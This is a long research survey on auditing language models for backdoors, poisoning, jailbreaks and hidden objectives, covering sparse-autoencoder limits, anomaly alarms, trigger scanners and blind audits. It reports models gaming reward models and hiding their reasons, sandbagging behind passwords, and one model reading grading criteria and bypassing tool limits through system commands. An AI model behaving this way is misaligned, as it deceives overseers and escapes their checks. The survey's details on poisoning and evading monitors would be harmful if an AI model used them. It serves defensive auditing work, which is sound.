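In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed how rare a working backdoor trigger can be. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

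The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. With one trigger per poisoned document, the trigger's frequency was

$$\frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

By Anthropic's rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of learning one for this trigger. That is more than 80 times as many as Anthropic's largest SAE had. If the model's activations had 4,096 dimensions, the encoder and decoder together would have about 8 trillion weights, roughly 600 times as many as the model itself.

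The problem gets worse as models grow. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 triggers made up 1 token in 48 million. If 250 documents were still enough in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the trigger would make up 1 token in 40 billion. The auditor's dictionary therefore has to keep growing, even though the attacker does no extra work.

The gibberish is much easier to find than the trigger. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, mostly gibberish, which is about 1 in every 620,000 tokens of the largest training set. An SAE with 12 million live latents could well learn a latent for the gibberish. But corrupted text is common on the web, so an auditor who found this latent would have little reason to suspect an attack.

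A backdoor's signal could also be an exception to the rule, which Anthropic derived from ordinary words. SAE training penalizes squared error, so representing a signal ten times as strong as a typical feature's would reduce the error as much as representing a typical feature 100 times as frequent. Roughly ten million live latents might then be enough. This argument is rough, though, and the Gaperon experiments give little reason for optimism, because removing SAE features worked much less well when only 1 in 5,000 training examples contained a trigger.

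### Dead and dying latents

Larger dictionaries also tend to have a larger share of dead latents. Anthropic's largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as its smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. If that trend continued, an SAE would need about 19 billion latents to have a billion live ones. *ELROND* (2026) reports a small experiment on an image generator in which 32 times as many latents produced only six times as many active ones. These trends may not continue, since Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

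Dead latents are also hard to tell apart from very rare ones. A working latent for a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens has a 99 percent chance of staying inactive throughout Anthropic's ten-million-token test for dead latents. A latent for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has a 43 percent chance. An auditor who discards every latent that fails this test could therefore discard one that detects a backdoor trigger.

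The latents just above that level may be no better. For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model. About 60 percent of the latents formed a separate cluster, each active on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, so they responded to almost the same thing, and on one input 95 percent of them were active at once. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. Removing the whole cluster lowered a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92 to 91 percent.

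A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these latents were gradually becoming dead. A latent's weights change only when it is active, so its decline slows as it activates less often. If so, its frequency would reflect when training stopped rather than how common any concept is. Nanda found this persuasive, though it does not easily explain why a second SAE, trained from a different starting point, had a cluster with almost the same direction.

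This was one small SAE, and its training had a bug. In the original Anthropic study that Nanda was replicating, only 7 percent of latents were in such a cluster, and the SAEs Nanda later trained on a two-layer model had few such latents. But in a dictionary like Nanda's, an auditor who started with the rarest latents would spend more than half the inspection on copies of one meaningless direction. Checking for duplicate encoder directions beforehand would avoid most of that wasted effort.

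### Rare latents from one training run to the next

One way to check whether a latent reflects something in the model is to train the SAE again and see if the latent reappears. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared.

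Rare latents do worst on this test. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The most frequent latents appeared in all nine, while the least frequent appeared in only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* also gives figures for Pythia-160M, using an SAE with 16,384 latents.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
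|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The top two rows show the rare latents, which are active on fewer than 10 tokens per million. Individual latents varied a lot, and some rare ones matched well. Frequency is also a weaker guide between the extremes. Paulo and Belrose found many latents that appeared in only one SAE but were active more often than latents that appeared in all nine.

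How well the latents match between runs depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the frequency of the features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93 percent of latents matched between runs in a dictionary of only 15 latents. An auditor who builds a huge dictionary to reach rare features should expect much less agreement.

A latent that appears in one SAE training run but not another can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found a latent that clearly responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases but had no counterpart in a second SAE. Each training run seems to miss some real features that another run finds.

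Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this more closely using 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small older model. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

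Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered similar directions in every run. The SAEs seem to have found the same region of the model's activity and divided it up differently. An auditor could therefore learn more by studying related unstable latents together than by labeling each one separately.

These results are not direct evidence about triggers. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and both figures are above the threshold for a common feature. The small average effect of the unstable latents is also weak evidence about a backdoor, which would have no effect on text without the trigger.

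Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labeling still produced explanations that scored well, but most of the latents did not reappear across runs. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

Training several SAEs and pooling their latents would help an auditor find more features. If each run had an independent 30 percent chance of learning a particular feature, at least one of five runs would learn it 83 percent of the time. But every run is more likely to learn common features than rare ones, so all five SAEs could easily miss the same rare trigger. Keeping only the latents that recur across runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did to build a more stable dictionary, would remove many dubious latents, but it could also remove a latent for a rare trigger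 that only one run learned.

### Latents that stay silent

Even a real feature with a correct label may be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measures how often a latent is active on new text that closely resembles passages known to activate it. The researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Human judges confirmed that the new passages were similar enough for a fair test.

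Most latents did well, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores in one SAE, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics might not activate on an algebra problem because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra. The inactivity of a latent for harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a request is harmless.

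Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Adjusting for activation frequency did not change the trend. An auditor who uses a larger SAE to capture rarer features will therefore also get features that miss more of what they should detect.

Within a single SAE, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06), so rarer latents were not noticeably less sensitive. However, the study had already excluded nearly all rare latents by requiring a minimum number of activations. It then excluded latents that did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. This second filter removed an average of 35 percent of latents in one collection of smaller SAEs, and between 51 and 79 percent in another collection of larger ones. A latent that detects a trigger from cues spread over a long conversation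 would probably fail this filter even if it were common.

### Training on the right text

A billion-latent dictionary may be unnecessary if the auditor knows roughly what to look for. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) train an ordinary SAE further on text about one subject, which makes concepts from that subject more common in the training data. They call the result a specialized SAE.

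In one test, the researchers used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed and searched a large collection of web text for similar passages. They trained an SAE for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the 13.9 million tokens they found. At the same sparsity, the specialized SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE that had continued training on general web text. Its latents also covered more of the rare words in physics papers. The results for toxic text were similar. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the test text had a different format from the seed.

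The same method would make it far easier for an SAE to learn the trigger in the poisoning experiment. If a search collected 13.9 million tokens that included all 250 poisoned documents, the trigger would make up about 1 token in 56,000. By Anthropic's rule, the SAE would then need about 56,000 live latents instead of a billion. But the auditor would need access to the training data and a seed that resembled the poisoned documents, since a search for physics text would be unlikely to find them.

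Even within the chosen subject, some concepts are rarer than others, and ordinary training still favors the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the usual SAE loss on example *i*, *N* is the number of examples in a training batch, and *t* sets the amount of tilt. As *t* approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As *t* becomes very large, it approaches the loss on the worst example. Each example's influence on the next training step is proportional to

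$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Suppose a batch has 99 ordinary examples with a loss of 0.1 and one example of a rare concept with a loss of 2. Ordinary training gives each example a weight of 1 percent. Setting *t* = 5 gives the rare example a weight of about 99 percent, which strongly pushes the SAE toward learning a latent for it.

Muhamed and colleagues found that the tilted loss made latents easier to interpret and better at detecting concepts, but made control over the model less precise. The loss can't help with a concept that is missing from the batch. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up in about one batch in 244,000, so the auditor still has to find text that contains the trigger first. The tilt would also favor garbled text if the SAE reconstructed it badly.

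The best practical result in the paper comes from a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied partly on gender. The researchers used SAE features to find and remove the gender information. Using specialized SAEs instead of ordinary ones raised accuracy by 12.5 percent on the group the classifier got wrong most often, such as male nurses. Because gender is not a rare concept and the experiment did not use the tilted loss, this result is better evidence for training SAEs on relevant text than for their ability to find very rare features.

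### Choosing a dictionary for safety concepts

An auditor also has to choose among SAEs with different settings, and labeling every latent in each one to compare them would be expensive. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, developed a cheaper test based on pairs of queries. One query in each pair concerns a safety topic, and the other is as similar as possible without it. For example, a pair might ask how extremist groups recruit teenagers and how sports clubs do. For each latent *k*, they measured the share of *n* pairs in which it was active only on the query with the safety topic:

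$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i})$$

*Q* is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not. *C* is the query that includes the topic, and *D* is the one that doesn't. The score does not measure how often the latent is active in ordinary text, so a very rare latent can still score highly.

Weng and colleagues trained five SAEs on one MLP layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and counted the latents that scored above 0.25. They then labeled the latents to find out how many safety features each SAE contained.

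| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Latents passing the pair test | Safety features after labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The pair test ranked the five SAEs correctly before any labeling. Reconstruction error would have been a poor guide, because the SAE with the lowest error had no usable safety features. An auditor who downloads a public SAE should therefore not assume that low reconstruction error makes it suitable for a safety audit.

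Weng and colleagues also reduced the cost of checking labels by 55 percent by having a language model predict only whether a latent was active in each segment of a text, rather than its activity on every token. They labeled 1,758 safety features, covering pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. In the SAE with the most safety features, however, the labels predicted activity poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.29 between predicted and actual activity.

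Specialized SAEs and Safe-SAIL both require the auditor to name the domain first. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor doesn't know what to put in the seed text or remove from the paired query. A label database about pornography and violence could also lead someone worried about deception to overestimate what it covers.

### Concepts without their own latent

A model can also represent a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The model may represent the missing London boroughs in the same way, with latents for local government, south London and a nearby landmark active together. Such a combination can be rare even if each latent in it is common.

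An auditor who finds no latent for a dangerous concept therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. Searching for combinations of latents is impractical without some idea of what to look for, because 12 million live latents can form about 72 trillion pairs. An auditor who has examples of the concept can train a probe on the activations. The probe can combine many weak signals, so it doesn't need a latent for the concept. But examples are hard to find for a trigger that appeared in 250 documents among 260 billion tokens.

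## Whether unusual internal activity is a useful alarm

Instead of reading rare features one by one, an auditor can set up an alarm that flags inputs on which the model's internal activity looks unusual, and investigate only those. The alarm may catch even a trigger that has no latent in the dictionary, if using the trigger disturbs that activity. It needs no feature labels, and some versions need no dictionary. But it can only catch a flaw that occurs while it is running, and it can also flag harmless inputs, so it is useful only if reviewers can handle the number of false flags for each real one.

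### The normal reason for an output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model normally predicts an image of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay in the vault. If a thief is going to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same image for a different reason. Because the predictions look the same in both cases, ARC wants to look inside the model and check whether the normal reason explains the prediction.

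A model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way. A routine coding request may trigger a backdoor, while the model handles a question about an obscure orchid as it handles most questions. ARC hopes that detecting unusual processing would also expose a deceptive model. Such a model's answers would vary during training because its beliefs vary, but after release they might vary because it is choosing what to reveal.

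ARC suggests backdoors as a test case, and expects it to be far easier to recognize an attack in progress than to find a backdoor without seeing the trigger. The main advantage for an auditor is that the attacker supplies the trigger, which a search through rare features might never find. The drawback is that the attack has already begun. When a case is flagged, ARC would shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or people may be unable to supervise the model properly on such cases.

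In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a "reason" and thought that finding the reasons behind a large model's behavior might be impossible. Most tests have therefore used a simpler substitute, the distance of the activations from their normal range.

### Distance from normal

The auditor first runs the model on trusted inputs, on which it behaves normally, and records the activations. The average **μ** gives the center of normal activity, and the covariance matrix **Σ** describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which directions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input with activations **x** is

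$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two are independent. A shift of 5 from the average in the first direction gives a distance of 0.5, while a shift of 1 in the second gives a distance of 10.

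The formula therefore gives extra weight to rare features, so the auditor gets a strong signal from one even without knowing what it means. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of trusted inputs, always at the same strength and independently of other features. When it is active, it alone puts the input √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations from the average. That is about 10 for a feature active on 1 input in 100, and about 316 for 1 in 100,000.

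If a feature is never active on the trusted inputs, its variance is zero and the formula no longer works. An auditor with an SAE can instead count how many features are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted ones. Of all the alarms, this one is the most similar to a search for rare features.

### Tests on quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested such alarms on "quirky" models. It had fine-tuned these models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule when the prompt named Bob. The detector received only Alice examples as trusted data and then had to pick out the Bob examples. EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector in the original experiment. But that detector could have succeeded just by detecting an unfamiliar name.

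*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names of each kind. The trusted data contained four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contained the other 12 names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. The table shows average AUROCs for several detectors, with a dash where there is no result.

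| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Number of SAE features never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.74 |
| Distance from normal effects on the output, estimated by attribution | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.64 | – |
| Activations, with access to unlabeled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Counting new SAE features did no better than measuring distance in the raw activations. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that the SAE added almost nothing, although it came from the original Llama model and could have missed features that the quirky fine-tuning created.

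Results varied widely between tasks. On several kinds of arithmetic, the best detectors had a perfect AUROC in both models. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, no better than guessing, although Llama had learned the faulty rule. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that performance depended closely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were. These averages were closer together in Llama, the more capable model. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behavior that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

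Harmless differences between the trusted and test data also interfered with detection. In a set of science questions, more than 99 percent of the correct answers in the trusted data were "true", while more than 99 percent in the test data were "false". The detectors' average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52, probably because the normal test questions looked unusual too. An auditor who uses last year's conversations as trusted data could run into the same problem when users start asking about a new subject.

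Two methods from 2026 try to define normal processing more precisely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The reference model learns harmless differences between the two but has no examples of the triggered behavior to copy, so a large gap on a new prompt is suspicious. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to ARC's question about reasons. It checks whether a new input relies on the same mechanisms as trusted ones, using influence functions to estimate how much two examples depend on the same weights. Both methods assume the trusted data doesn't contain the trigger. If an attacker slipped triggered examples into it, the backdoor could look normal.

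### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 1 transcript in 100,000 is bad, and an alarm catches 90 percent of the bad ones while flagging 1 percent of the good ones. In ten million transcripts, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 100,000 good ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 would be correct. If each flag took five minutes to check, reviewers would spend more than 90 hours for each bad transcript they found.

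In general, if a share *r* of transcripts is bad, and the alarm flags a share *c* of the bad ones and *q* of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)q}$$

Catching every bad transcript instead of 90 percent would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1 in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to nearly half. Using the original alarm on a riskier set of transcripts, in which 1 in 100 was bad, would also raise it to nearly half. An alarm that is nearly useless on everyday conversations can therefore be quite useful on suspicious ones.

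Requiring two alarms to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two alarms like the one above would jointly flag 81 percent of bad transcripts and 1 in 10,000 good ones, so about 1 flag in 13 would be real. But Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 or more between detectors that used activations in different ways, so these detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes. Detectors based on attribution were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve results.

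The arithmetic gets worse when each feature has its own alarm. If an auditor monitors 1,000 independent features and flags any transcript on which at least one exceeds its 99th percentile, the chance of flagging a good transcript is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

Only about 1 good transcript in 23,000 would go unflagged. With ten features, the alarm would flag about 10 percent of good transcripts. To flag only 1 percent with 1,000 features, the auditor would have to set each threshold at about the 99.999th percentile, and would need well over 100,000 ordinary transcripts to estimate it. Real features often occur together, which reduces the number of flagged transcripts, but an auditor still can't put an alarm on every rare feature in a dictionary of millions. The auditor needs a short list, and so again has to decide which features to include.

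### Flagging Mythos Preview's training transcripts

When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during post-training, it chose SAE features by concept. It used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task), unsafe behavior, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and added features that had stood out in earlier investigations. It then regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. It counted a transcript as suspicious if that value reached the 99th percentile of a separate calibration set.

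This 99th-percentile threshold can flag both rare and common features. If a feature is active in fewer than 1 percent of calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, so any activity exceeds the threshold. A feature that is active in every transcript has to be unusually strong to exceed it. Longer transcripts have more chances to exceed any threshold.

Claude helped sort the flagged transcripts into groups and remove the irrelevant ones, and people then reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic describes three episodes out of many that the system found:

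- Mythos Preview searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search.
- The model couldn't finish a web-browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run system commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
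- A task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active.

In the third case, emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for it could teach it to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as wrong to ignore, and that this tendency could spread to other behavior. A monitor that checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed this risk.

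In these episodes, feature alarms led reviewers to real problems in a frontier model's training, some of which Anthropic then fixed. We can't tell how efficient the alarms are, because Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of flags or the share that were false. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, is also an easier place to find problems, since shortcuts like these are probably much more common there than serious misconduct is in ordinary use. Anthropic never used the feature activations directly as a training signal, which seems wise because a model trained against an alarm could learn to misbehave without setting it off.

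### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

An auditor may want to find a backdoor's trigger before an attacker uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that tries to make the model output the trigger. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and has it generate text from there, using 510 different sampling settings. In the test models, between 42 and 95 percent of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. The scanner then collects strings that recur across the texts and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

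To score a candidate, the scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next, because the backdoor narrows its choice of outputs.
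- The model's usual reply becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether any substantially changes the output. The backdoor can often be activated without the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated it about half the time.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The clean-model result also covers only the test for fixed outputs, not the one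 for insecure code.

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner ranked part of the hostile sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings it had selected.

The tests favored the scanner because about half of the examples used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger. An attacker may need the trigger in only a tiny share of the training data, such as the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. A model may memorize so few examples less thoroughly, or leak them less often. The final check also depends on knowing what kind of harm to expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected the insecure-code backdoors with a program that looks for security flaws, which would miss biased medical advice.

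The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers. A model that gives wrong doses only to French-speaking doctors who ask about medication would have no single trigger phrase to leak. An attacker could also train a model to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the weights and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

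Within those limits, the scanner can find a trigger even if the SAE hasn't learned it, which a feature search can't do. It can also help feature searches, because an auditor who has a working trigger can run the model with and without it and see which features change.

### When the warning sign is a missing feature

All these alarms detect something present, such as an unusual activation or a suspicious string. But sometimes the warning sign is a feature that should be active and isn't. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied this in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A request framed as fiction, for example, may activate ordinary storytelling features that suppress a feature the model needs in order to refuse, without any harmful feature becoming active.

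A distance-based alarm can easily miss this. By the same calculation, when a feature that is active on a share *p* of trusted inputs is *inactive*, it puts the input √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) standard deviations from the average. If the feature is normally active on 99 percent of inputs, its absence gives a distance of about 10. If it is active on 1 in 1,000, the distance is only 0.03, because the feature is usually absent anyway. To detect the absence, the alarm would have to take into account that this particular input should have activated the feature. An auditor could help by adding refused harmful requests to the trusted data, so that the covariance matrix reflects which features normally accompany them.

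Swain and Dutta used transcoders to look for suppressed features in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input. For each model, they picked 50 features that were more active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones. They then removed each feature and checked whether the model still refused. Between 78 and 100 percent of these features changed at least one refusal into compliance. Changing one refusal is an easy test to pass, but removing the most influential single feature turned refusal into compliance in 82.5 percent of trials.

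They also compared refused requests with reworded versions that got the model to comply. In the three instruction-tuned models they tested this way, 20 of 30 safety features became less active after the rewording, one by as much as 80 percent. In 19 of those 20 cases, the features that suppress them became more active. To test the cause, they left the prompt unchanged and made the suppressing features eight times as active. The safety features' activity fell by 42 percent on average, and the models complied with 29 percent of the requests they had refused. When they amplified random features by the same amount, the models complied with only 5 percent.

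Restoring one suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal seems to depend on several features. An alarm that monitored only one safety feature would be easy to defeat.

Swain and Dutta rank the features they confirmed by removal with a score they call counterfactual activation potential:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \text{SC}(f)$$

Here *z*_α measures how strongly refused prompts push the feature toward activity, and *z*_γ measures how strongly other features suppress it, both relative to the average confirmed feature. SC is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the feature is removed. The score is meant to be high only when all three are high, but it can also be positive when *z*_α and *z*_γ are both below average, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. An auditor should therefore check the three parts separately.

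The paper also compares frequency and strength as ways to choose features. Ranking features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts favored general-purpose ones. Ranking by the difference in strength was worse, because all of the top 50 were active on only one to three refused prompts. Swain and Dutta therefore combined the two measures and required a feature to be active on at least ten refused prompts. Their example of a misleading general-purpose feature was active on 69 percent of refused prompts and 41 percent of harmless ones, but it later turned out to be one of the most important. Removing it turned 81 percent of refusals into compliance, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature just because it is also active on harmless text.

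Narrow features could matter as much as broad ones. Swain and Dutta closely examined ten features in one model. Removing a feature for requests to disclose confidential information changed 85 percent of refusals, while removing the broadest feature, which covered nearly every kind of harm, changed 49 percent. They suggest that other features can compensate for the loss of a broad feature but not a narrow one.

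It is still unclear whether these measurements would make a good alarm. A probe based on them distinguished harmless prompts from refused harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.79 in one model and 0.72 in another, better than probes on raw feature activations. But a model that refuses a request has already handled it safely. The harder test would be to distinguish harmless prompts from successful jailbreaks, in which the safety features stop activating.

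## How to spend a limited auditing budget

Researchers have tested most probes, alarms and rankings on flaws they already knew about. Blind audits are a harder test because investigators have to find a planted flaw without knowing what it is. In four such exercises from 2025 and 2026, successful investigators usually noticed odd behavior or asked a well-chosen question, then used features or training data to explain what they had found. They rarely worked down a list of features.

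### A hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest between four teams of researchers. Anthropic had invented 52 errors that might occur in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing the errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide its reasons. Claude also exploited the other five, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

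All four teams received the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. Those three found the hidden objective, and the team without the data failed.

The best team succeeded after one researcher spent 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One responded to descriptions of reward model errors, and the training passages that activated it most were the incriminating documents. The team chose features by the prompts that activated them, so the features' overall frequency didn't matter.

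Anthropic later found that the SAE had been less essential than it seemed, because semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the same kind of documents from the same sentence. The SAE did better than semantic search when the search began with odd model behavior. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

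Four teams are too few for firm conclusions about methods. Real flaws may also have no small set of documents that explains them.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, in which a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team also added distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers.

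The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. Training the missed sandbagger on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. However, the team cleared the other sandbagger because it had no time to train that model on the tool-use tasks it was failing, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

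The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterward, the researchers tried public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both sandbaggers came from. They looked at the highest-ranking features by strength and frequency, which is close to starting with common features. Some looked suspicious, including features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and these were more prominent in the sandbaggers than in the original Llama.

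But the original Llama looked suspicious too. Its top feature on the tests was for explaining why it couldn't fulfill an unethical request, although it hadn't explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have accused an honest model of sandbagging on that evidence. The ranking also missed a relevant feature in one sandbagger, for acknowledging that information might be wrong. That feature stood out only when the researchers compared its activity on tests and on ordinary chat, and it only weakly tracked how much the model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team, even though they knew by then which models were sandbagging.

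### Audits by AI agents

Sheshadri and colleagues could run far more audits because their investigator was an AI agent. It examined each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behavior. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used another model to write varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
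|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped mainly with easy targets. The five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had only mild training against confessing it. They lowered average success by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

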